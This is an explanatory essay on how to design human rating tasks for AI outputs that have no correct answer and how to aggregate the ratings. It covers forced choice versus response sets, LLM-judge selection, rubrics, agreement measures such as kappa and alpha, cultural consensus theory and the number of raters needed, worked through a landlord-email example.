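# Combining Human Ratings of AI Outputs and Inferring What a Requester Wants When There Is No Correct Answer

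## What ratings can measure when there is no correct answer

Much of what people ask AI systems for, such as a news summary, a research plan, advice for a grieving person or a redrafted email, can be good or bad but has no correct version to compare it with. Developers therefore ask people to judge these outputs, and then reduce the judgements to a score, a ranking or a choice. But people make mistakes, and even careful people who make no mistakes disagree.

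An *item* is one thing to judge, usually a user's request together with an AI system's response. A *rater* is a person who judges items, and a *rating* is what the rater reports. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish two common formats. In single-output grading, the rater judges one response for a property such as helpfulness. In pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two responses is better. Either format is usually a *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick exactly one option even when two seem defensible. An evaluator can instead ask for a *response set*, which is all the options the rater considers reasonable. *Aggregation* is any rule that turns several ratings into one score, label, ranking or distribution. An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates outputs in place of people.

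To compare two AI systems, an evaluator gives both the same requests and counts how often raters prefer the first system's response, which is that system's win rate. Developers also use ratings to train systems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which raters compare pairs of responses, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts those preferences, and they then adjust the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly. The developers' assumptions about the ratings therefore affect how the language model behaves.

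### Why ground truth is missing

*Ground truth* is a correct answer, independent of the raters, against which a rating can be marked right or wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that the ground truth for an item may be unknown or contested, that a single true value may not exist, and that a team that had ground truth for every item would not need raters. Teams instead use a "gold label", typically an expert's rating or the majority of several ratings, which they treat as correct. How reasonable this is depends on why ground truth is missing.

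Sometimes the fact exists and costs too much to check. Take a research proposal written by a language model. Either the proposed method works or it doesn't, and somebody could find out by doing the work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid for exactly that. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, 24 of the ideas coming from a language model and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, and reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects. On paper, the model's ideas had averaged 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ones. After execution the averages were 4.1 and 4.8, a reversal too small to tell from chance with 43 projects. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by now, so the study is no guide to what current systems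 can propose. It is good evidence about ratings, though. Expert reviewers had seen a clear advantage that disappeared once somebody did the experiments. (Even here the "outcome" is another set of reviewers' scores, only better-informed ones.)

An evaluator who cannot spend 103 hours per item has to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. The right answer for each pair is defined as the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for scores given with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77%. These steps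 improve *reliability*, the extent to which other raters from the same pool would give the same result. They don't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, and the execution study is a reason not to assume so.

Raters can also disagree because the criterion is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot writes a birthday toast containing the line "William is such a Cheesehead!", and a rater must say whether the line is derogatory toward a person or group. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) uses this line as an example. An American rater may read the word as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Both have followed the instruction, and learning more about William would not show that either is wrong,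 because the instruction does not specify whose understanding of the word counts. The paper distinguishes this ambiguity from vagueness, where the instruction does not specify how rude a remark must be to count as derogatory. An evaluator who adopts one answer as the gold label will penalise a system for giving the other. In the paper's simulation, such scoring understated a system's true performance, and by more as the share of these items grew.

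Information can also be missing from the item. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, but the rater sees only the text. A better rubric doesn't help here because the rater needs context. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested extra context and better guidelines separately on ratings of word similarity and toxic comments. Extra context cut individual raters' uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of items. Guidelines from group deliberation cut disagreement between raters by 22.2% and 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. But context can also make people surer of opposite answers, and when Chen and Zhang added it to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%.

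In other cases, raters all understand the item and the question but want different things. Suppose a user types "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply speaks of the strength that faith can bring, and another says that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and reports a survey of 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose a favourite among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. Within every country, people differed widely in whether they favoured replies with traditional or secular values. A devout reader and a secular one can agree completely about what the two replies contain and still prefer different ones. A longer rubric would bring their ratings together only by telling one of them to ignore their own preference,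 and the rubric's author would then be making the choice for them.

Raters also make ordinary errors because they get tired, skim, or misread the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and separates systematic variation, which a statistical model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. People who run evaluations are too quick to blame disagreement on rater error. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated items with low agreement as bad work and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or from items that nobody could have judged.

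### Four things to estimate

The evaluator also has to decide what quantity the ratings are supposed to estimate. One candidate is the *latent quality* of an item: an unobserved property that, on the evaluator's assumption, the ratings reflect with error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the idea, in its simplest form, as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

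where $Y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, $\mu_j$ is the true value of the item, the same for everyone, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. The error need not be random. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed the scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles on 7-point scales. Some raters were consistently harsh, others consistently lenient, and one kept largely to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. The adjustment makes sense only if there is one quality there to recover.

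If there isn't, the target may be the spread of opinion in a population. Chew and colleagues then give each rater a separate truth,

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

in which $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how rater $i$ interprets or values item $j$. What the evaluator wants to know is how $\mu_{ij}$ varies across some group of people, and the group needs naming, since a sample of software engineers will not reveal what tenants think. The choice between the two equations affects what counts as a mistake. Chew and colleagues tried both on a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and then reviewed the labels two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). When they counted only the labels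 that a rater later rejected as their own, the variation between items almost vanished (0.05) and the variation between raters rose to 1.19. With four raters that last figure is rough, but the shift is very large for a change of definition.

A company that must ship one default reply needs a *collective decision*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that when disagreement can't be eliminated, there is no single true preference to find, so the task is to choose a principled way of combining people's preferences. More ratings will measure those preferences more precisely, but someone still has to decide on other grounds how much weight a strong objection from a few people should carry against mild approval from many.

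Last, the evaluator may care about one requester's *goal*, which is what that person wants to achieve. The request may state it only in part. Other people's ratings are evidence of this goal only to the extent that those people resemble the requester and know the circumstances. The requester's own choices, ratings and edits are better evidence, but analyzing them requires separate methods.

Five ratings are enough to distinguish the first three targets. Suppose five raters score the secular reply to the grieving user 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

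The natural summary of latent quality is the mean, 3.2, with a standard error of about 0.9. If we know from other items that the two raters who gave a 1 score a point lower than the rest, adding that point back raises the estimate to 3.6. On this reading, the reply is middling and the raters are noisy, even though none of them gave it a 3.

The mean doesn't show the spread of opinion, so the right summary is the whole distribution. Three of the five raters (60%) gave the reply a 4 or 5, and two (40%) gave it a 1, the lowest score. Five raters are too few to estimate the population's opinion precisely. If they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) for the share of the population that would give a 4 or 5 is roughly 23% to 88%.

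Whether to ship the reply depends on the company's rule. A company that ships any reply that most raters score at 4 or higher would ship this one. A company that requires a mean of 3.5 would not, and neither would one that blocks any reply to which two raters give the lowest score. An alternative reply with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 also has a mean of 3.2, so an evaluator who reported only the means would record a tie. Yet a company using the majority rule would choose the first reply, which divides raters, while one trying to avoid strong objections would choose the bland alternative.

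The five scores hardly help predict how the person who typed "I'm struggling with a loss" would react to the response. If that person is devout, the two raters who gave a 1 may be the only ones who reacted as the user would.

### The landlord email

The rest of the discussion uses a simpler request as its example. A user pastes in a long email about a repair and asks an assistant to "make this email to my landlord shorter". The assistant produces two drafts. Draft X is a dense 80 words and omits the user's deadline for the repair. Draft Y is 120 words, in bullets, and keeps the deadline. Both are shorter than the original, but raters disagree about which is better.

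Splits of this kind are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. After excluding ties and slight preferences, the study found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes, of which a pair could have several. Length was a cause in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, format in 20% and 32%, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. These three causes also divide drafts X and Y. Errors in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected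 by chance, of just under 0.6).

This task involves all three kinds of missing ground truth. Whether the landlord would act sooner on X or on Y is a fact, but the user will send only one email, and the reply may take weeks. "Shorter" is vague about how short the email should be, and it leaves open whether the assistant may drop a deadline. Some people like bullets in an email to a landlord, while others find them curt.

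The value of a majority for X would depend on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. It could be decent evidence of what people in general think a shortened email looks like, or a reason to make the assistant's default drafts terse, but it is weak evidence of what this user wants. If the goal is brevity, X is better, and its missing deadline may not matter. Y is better if the goal is to get the landlord to fix the boiler by Friday, and its 40 extra words then matter little. The request fits both goals, so the raters have to guess, without knowing whether the landlord has already ignored two emails.

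## Designing the question that raters answer

The same people can judge drafts X and Y of the landlord email differently depending on whether the evaluator asks "How good is this draft, from 1 to 5?" or "Which draft would you rather send?" The wording also limits what the evaluator can learn from the answers, and adding more raters doesn't remove that limit.

### Scores or comparisons

A score helps when the evaluator must decide whether a draft is good enough to use, since a comparison only shows which of two drafts is better, and both may be bad. Scoring ten systems also takes only ten judgments per request, while comparing every pair takes 45.

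Some raters are harsher than others. If a lenient rater scores only draft X and a harsh one scores only draft Y, the difference in scores may come entirely from the raters. Evaluators can correct for this, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did, but they need enough ratings from each person to estimate how harsh that person is. In a comparison, the same rater sees both drafts, so a habit of marking everything a point low doesn't affect the result.

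Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, though. The vote of a rater who slightly prefers X counts as much as the vote of one who finds X unusable. Seeing two drafts together probably also changes what people notice. Raters can easily overlook that X omits the deadline until they see Y beside it with the deadline in a bullet. This helps if the evaluator wants to catch omissions, but it distorts the results if the aim is to learn how satisfied people would be with X alone. Comparison is usually better for choosing between two systems, and scoring is usually better for deciding whether either is fit to use.

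### One answer or every reasonable answer

Suppose the question is "Is draft X an acceptable shortening of this email?", with the answers Yes and No. A rater may think that Yes is right if the user only wanted brevity and No is right if the deadline mattered. A forced choice makes that rater pick one and discards the rest of the judgement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their paper on missing gold labels, model the loss for a single item as

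$$O = F(E\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the distribution of response sets, meaning the share of raters who would accept each possible set of answers after careful thought. If the options are Yes and No, the possible sets are only Yes, only No, and both. The matrix $E$ gives the probability that a rater who would accept one set on reflection reports another by mistake, for instance because they skimmed the draft. The matrix $F$ describes how raters turn the set they have in mind into a single pick. $O$ is the share of raters who pick each option, which is all the evaluator sees under forced choice. The model assumes that, for a given item, raters with the same response set make mistakes and pick options with the same probabilities, which may not be true of real raters.

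If nobody slips, $E$ drops out, and for a Yes/No question the model becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{Yes}} \\ O_{\text{No}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{Yes}} \\ \theta_{\text{No}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}$$

where $f$ is the probability that a rater who accepts both answers picks Yes.

Suppose every rater in a flexible population finds both answers acceptable and picks each with equal probability, so $\theta = (0, 0, 1)$ and $f = 0.5$. In a divided population, half the raters accept only Yes and half accept only No, so $\theta = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Both populations split evenly between Yes and No, so collecting more forced choices would not distinguish them. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to ship draft X, because everyone in the flexible population would accept it, while half of the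 divided population would find it unacceptable.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, $\theta$ is identifiable from $O$ only if the task is fully specified, that is, the options leave each rater exactly one reasonable answer. $F$ has a row for every option and a column for every response set, so there are more unknowns than equations once some raters can accept more than one option. This is true even if $f$ is known exactly. With $f = 0.5$, a population in which a quarter accept only Yes, a quarter accept only No and half accept both would also split 50/50.

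One remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and define it, for example as "Yes and No are both reasonable". Everyone in the flexible population would then choose Maybe, and the divided population would still split between Yes and No. Without a definition, raters can also use Maybe to mean "I can't tell" or "only just acceptable", so different kinds of rater would again give the same answer. "Tie" in a comparison needs a definition too, because some raters will use it for drafts of equal quality and others for drafts whose ranking depends on what the user wants.

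The other remedy is to ask for the response set directly: "Select all answers that could reasonably apply." Everyone in the flexible population would tick both Yes and No, while in the divided population half would tick Yes and half would tick No. This works well with few options and badly with many. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and for data with eight ratings per item Guerdan and colleagues merged the five points into two. The code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggests that response sets may even be easier for raters on a Yes/No question, because they don't have to settle on one answer. It also suggests that long lists of options may slow raters down, though how much is still unknown.

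Response sets don't correct raters' slips. Suppose one in five raters in the flexible population notices only the case for Yes. Then $E\theta = (0.2, 0, 0.8)$, and 60% say Yes under forced choice. Careful raters who lean slightly towards Yes, with $f = 0.6$, would produce the same 60%. Response sets separate the two cases, because the careful raters would all tick both boxes and a fifth of the others would leave No blank. But the evaluator would still have to check those raters' attention or ask them again to find out that the blank was a slip and not an opinion.

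### How forced choices select the wrong LLM judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model because teams often choose an LLM judge by measuring how well its ratings agree with people's, and forcing raters to pick one answer can make a worse judge look better. For example, 40% of people might accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 50% might accept only "not toxic", and 10% might accept either but choose "not toxic" when they must pick one. The forced-choice split would then be 40% toxic and 60% not toxic.

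Judge P, run many times on the comment, has exactly the same response sets as the people. The only difference is that it answers "toxic" when both options are reasonable, so its forced-choice split is 50/50. Judge Q gives "not toxic" as the only reasonable answer 60% of the time and both answers the other 40%, and it too resolves the doubtful cases as "toxic". Its split is 40/60, a perfect match with people. An evaluator who saw only forced choices would select Q. But Q includes "not toxic" among its reasonable answers every time, while only 60% of people do. (The example is adapted from one in the paper.)

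The researchers simulated this with 50 artificial judges and 100 items. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions on doubtful items, measures based on majority labels often selected poor judges. When they leaned the same way, or when the task was fully specified, the choice of measure made little difference. Judges selected with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected with three per item on an underspecified one, so full specification also saved money. Slips damaged the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, but only the people made slips in the simulation.

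The larger experiment used 11 existing rating tasks and nine commercial language models. For the toxicity task, the researchers picked online comments on which people had disagreed. They prompted each model ten times per comment to select one option from "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", and ten times to select all that could reasonably apply. A good judge had to match people's decisions about which comments to suppress and correctly estimate how common toxic comments were. Across the 11 tasks, judges selected using the usual forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one comparison, the usual method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

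The 31% figure is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about people that nobody had checked by asking them. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who answered, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of probabilities taken from the language models' own behaviour. The best forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions of answers and not just majorities, did nearly as well as response sets until that probability reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3. An evaluator who already has forced-choice data can check the assumption by collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 ratings and estimating how forced choices translate into response sets. In the experiment, this recovered most of the benefit.

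### One overall score or a rubric

An overall question leaves each rater to decide what counts. A *rubric* splits the judgement into separate criteria, which raters usually answer with yes or no. For the landlord email, the criteria might be that the draft has fewer than 100 words, keeps the deadline, names the fault and is polite. Suppose X fails only on the deadline and Y only on length. Both score three out of four, so the rubric shows where the drafts differ but not which is better. If the evaluator counts the deadline double, Y wins by four points to three, but that weight is a judgement about what users want that no rater made.

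Evaluators can also give a criterion extra weight by accident. A rubric that lists "keeps the deadline" and "tells the landlord when to act" as separate criteria counts the deadline twice. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians guarded against this by letting each medical claim score only once within an item, merging or splitting criteria that overlapped. Seven specialists wrote the criteria for each item, three colleagues checked the evidence and two independent reviewers settled disputes. The clinicians also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, treating "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" as different claims.

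The right length for a rubric depends on the task. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical language models, short rubrics missed the core of a case and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 yes/no criteria, and the team settled on 30 for every case. Rating a shortened email would take far fewer.

Rubrics are more work to write, but unlike a single overall grade, they let an evaluator change the question later without going back to the raters. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that accompany search results, against 41,180 medical criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid. The researchers could remove every criterion about seeking medical care and recalculate the accuracy scores.

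There is some evidence that yes/no criteria also bring automated ratings closer to those of experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated methods of evaluating personal health assistants with the judgements of six experts. Agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.787 for a tree of yes/no criteria and 0.431 for a baseline that scored whole answers against general principles. The two methods differed in content as well as format, so the content of the criteria may explain some of the difference. Neither figure measures how much the experts agreed with one another.

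Evaluators need to measure that agreement both on whether a criterion is any good and on whether a response meets it, because two physicians can agree that an answer meets a useless criterion. To check the criteria, *ConRub-Med* (2026) had two medical experts independently judge 272 machine-generated criteria for medical validity and other properties. To check the grading of responses, evaluators can compare physicians' grades in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations on which *Does the Citation Matter?* drew. It has 60,896 physician grades for 29,511 responses, or about two per response, on 34 shared criteria. Expertise does not guarantee agreement on either question, as the research proposals in the TASTE benchmark showed.

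A rubric also misses whatever its writers didn't think of. A draft addressed to the wrong landlord would get full marks on the four criteria above. Asking one overall question alongside the rubric takes raters little time and helps catch these gaps, because when a draft passes every criterion but still gets a 1 overall, a criterion is usually missing.

### Personal opinion or a shared standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which ask for the rater's own opinion, from prescriptive instructions, which ask the rater to apply a standard that someone else has written. Descriptive instructions suit an evaluator who wants to know how much opinions vary, while prescriptive ones suit a company that wants to know whether outputs comply with its policy.

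To see how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The groups had the following values of Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for many raters.

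| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group were told to apply a one-sentence definition at the top of the form, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were simply giving their opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The experiment covered only one task and one set of guidelines, so the exact size of the gap won't carry over to emails or research plans, but it is large enough to cast doubt on short definitions.

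High agreement in the prescriptive group shows that raters applied the same belief, but a bad policy with clear rules could produce equally high agreement. If the instructions for the landlord email said that a shortened version must keep every date, amount and request, nearly every rater would choose Y. The evaluator would learn that raters can spot a missing date, but not whether users mind losing one.

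The instructions also determine what a disagreement means. Under a prescriptive design, it means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the evaluator should find out which and fix it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. The evaluator can then tell whether two raters who disagree relied on different rules or read the same rule differently. Under a descriptive design, disagreement may be what the evaluator wanted to measure or may come from carelessness, and the evaluator cannot tell which from low agreement alone.

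When asked "Which draft is better?", some raters will answer for themselves and others will guess what the evaluator wants, because the question is neither descriptive (inviting their own opinions) nor prescriptive (setting a standard for them to apply). Röttger and colleagues argue that such data neither capture the range of opinion nor reflect one consistently applied standard. "Which draft would you rather send?" is a much better question because it makes clear that raters should give their own preference.

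### Who the raters are

If the question asks for opinions, the answers depend on who is asked. Research that Röttger and colleagues review found that non-Black raters were more likely than others to label African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to label random comments as toxic. Changing the panel can therefore change a system's toxicity score even if its outputs stay the same. Recruiting enough people from the chosen population is also expensive, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item. One study they cite used 641 raters and covered only 15 examples.

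Sometimes a narrow group of raters is the right one. Another study in their review asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists. For the landlord email, tenants who have had to chase a repair are a sensible choice for judging which draft people would want to send, but landlords would be better judges of which draft would get the boiler fixed.

Prescriptive ratings need raters who are trained to apply the guidelines and have enough time per item to look things up. Röttger and colleagues still recommend a varied group, because no guideline covers every case and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement. If the raters are all alike, they may fill a gap the same way, and nobody will notice it. For example, a team of former letting agents might all agree that a deadline in a tenant's email is rude, and the evaluator would mistake their shared opinion for a rule in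 the guidelines.

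## Measuring agreement and deciding how many raters are enough

Suppose two raters each check 100 shortened emails and mark every one "fine" or "not fine". Both say "fine" on 90 of them. On five emails only the first rater says "fine", and on another five only the second does. The simplest summary is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which the two give the same answer:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same answer}}{\text{all items}} = \frac{90}{100} = 0.90$$

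That looks reassuring, but two raters who said "fine" nearly every time without reading anything would also agree nearly every time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second raters give label $c$. The term $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept those shares but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each rater labeled 95 emails "fine", so $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05.

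The raters did no better than chance because they disagreed on all ten emails that either of them marked "not fine." If they had both said "fine" on 45 emails, both said "not fine" on 45 and split on the other ten, percentage agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80. The original low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are incompetent, because the batch had too few bad drafts to show much about whether they can spot one. Adding more bad drafts and measuring again would test this better.

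Kappa in this form handles two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number, and copes with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. For the 100 emails, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ is about 0.095, so alpha is also about −0.05.

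The evaluator has to choose how to measure disagreement between two ratings. For unordered labels, the measure is usually 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is often the squared difference. Suppose two raters give three drafts the scores 1 and 2, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4. Alpha is 0.83 with squared differences, because the raters are never more than one point apart, but 0.29 if the evaluator treats the scores as unordered labels, because the raters match on only one draft. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret if it is published without its disagreement measure.

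A single coefficient also doesn't show which items raters disagree on. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts each item by its own level of consensus. On a task with three raters, consensus is high if all three scores match, partial if two match and low if all differ. With six raters, the median often falls between two scores, so the paper uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If raters agree on 80 emails and split on the 20 that left out a deadline, the instructions probably need a rule about deadlines. Mild disagreement on all 100 would need a different fix.

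High agreement doesn't show that raters are measuring the right thing, with or without prescriptive guidelines. Two raters who both take "fine" to mean "under 100 words" will agree on almost every draft, and raters who make the same mistake also agree.

### Finding the cause of low agreement

The quickest check is to compute agreement separately for each pair of raters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports pairwise agreement among annotators who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. Several pairs, most notably those that included annotator 5, agreed very little or less than chance would predict. The study also removed annotators systematically and recalculated agreement, although the estimates became less steady as fewer annotators remained. A rater can stand out without being a bad one, as a lone tenant would on a panel of former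 letting agents.

The evaluator can then have raters repeat some items, ideally weeks later and mixed in with new ones. This separates people who hold different views from people who are inconsistent. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, a rating is the item's shared value $\mu_j$, plus the rater's stable difference $\delta_{ij}$, plus error $\varepsilon_{ij}$. If the three parts are independent, two correlations separate them:

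$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad r_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \operatorname{Var}(\delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Suppose the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items is 0.39, and the correlation between one person's first and second ratings is 0.80. Then 39% of the variance is common to everyone, 41% is stable difference between raters and 20% is inconsistency. If the repeat correlation were 0.45, only 6% would be stable difference, and the evaluator should look for tired raters or confusing items before reporting that opinions are diverse. Raters who remember their earlier answers will raise the repeat correlation, so the method tends to understate inconsistency.

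Stable differences between raters can still have several causes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political content. A rater who has misunderstood the scale is also consistent, so the evaluator has to ask raters for their reasons to tell the two cases apart.

The annotators in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) independently rated the difficulty of test questions on a scale from 0 to 5+, then met to discuss their differences. They traced some differences to misread words or terms, mainly among people who don't use English as their main daily language, some to questions beyond the annotators' knowledge, and some to cultural background. They could not explain a few ratings, possibly because they had been tired.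 Clearer wording would fix the misreadings, and better-qualified raters would fix the gaps in knowledge. The evaluator may want to keep the cultural differences.

### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about local plants or diseases without knowing the answers or who is likely to know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a model that uses the pattern of agreement between people to estimate the answers and how likely each person is to know them. This model started *cultural consensus theory*. Evaluators can use the model to test whether one shared answer key fits a set of ratings.

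The model assumes that there is one answer key for everybody, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Person $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$, their *competence*, and otherwise guesses among the $L$ options. Two people give the same answer if both know it, or by luck if at least one of them guesses, so the probability of a match is

$$m_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{L\,m_{ij} - 1}{L - 1} = D_i D_j$$

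After this correction for guessing, the agreement between any two people should equal the product of their competences. If a table of corrected agreement for all pairs has that form, one pattern accounts for nearly all the agreement, and the table's first eigenvalue (roughly, the strength of its main pattern) is much larger than its second. The usual rule of thumb for testing this is a ratio of at least 3 to 1, with no clearly negative competences.

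Suppose six raters judge whether each draft keeps everything important, answering yes or no. If they share one key and each has a competence of 0.8, every pair matches on 82% of drafts, or 0.64 after correction. The first eigenvalue is 3.84 and the rest are zero. Now suppose three raters care about deadlines and three don't. Raters in the same camp still match on 82% of drafts, but raters from different camps match on only 50%, or zero after correction. The two largest eigenvalues are then both 1.92, so the data fail the test for a single key. But if raters from different camps match on 70% of drafts, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.12 and 0.72. Their ratio is 4.3, so the data pass even though there are two camps. An evaluator whose data pass the test should still look at the items on which raters split.

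The threshold can also err in the other direction. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports eigenvalue ratios from 2.62 to 10.26 for eight sets of judgements. Four were below 3, including two sets of questions about state capitals, which have an answer key, yet the consensus model performed well on these datasets. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers a way to assess the model's fit without the eigenvalue ratio.

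The free R package *Romney* makes the classical test easy to run. It takes a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. It computes agreement between people, extracts the main pattern, uses that pattern to estimate each person's competence, and then estimates the most likely answers. The usual advice is to have at least 20 items, because agreement between two people is too unstable when measured on only a few.

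If the data don't fit the model, Romney and colleagues conclude that the questions don't belong to one coherent subject, that the people don't share knowledge of it, or that something else has gone wrong. Repeating questions and asking raters for their reasons can help to decide which. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist Boster asked people twice to name the manioc plants growing in a garden. Those who agreed most with others were also the most consistent in their own answers, as we would expect if agreement reflects knowledge. A rater with a firm minority taste, however, answers consistently but agrees with hardly anybody else.

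### How many raters each item needs

If raters differ mostly through independent errors, averaging several of them helps. Let $S$ be the variance of the items' shared values and $E$ the variance of everything else in a rating. The reliability of a single rater is $\rho_1 = S/(S+E)$. Averaging $k$ raters leaves $S$ alone and divides $E$ by $k$, which gives the *Spearman–Brown formula* for the reliability of the average:

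$$\rho_k = \frac{S}{S + E/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the formula to plan a study in which people rated the creativity of drawings by AI models. In an earlier collection of 11,075 human drawings, the reliability of a single rater was 0.39. Five raters would then have a reliability of $5 \times 0.39 / (1 + 4 \times 0.39) = 0.76$, and eight would reach 0.84. The study aimed for at least 0.75, which published guidelines treat as good. Solving the formula for that target gives

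$$k \ge \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

which is 4.7 at a reliability of 0.39, so five raters are enough. At 0.20 the rule requires 12 raters, and at 0.10 it requires 27.

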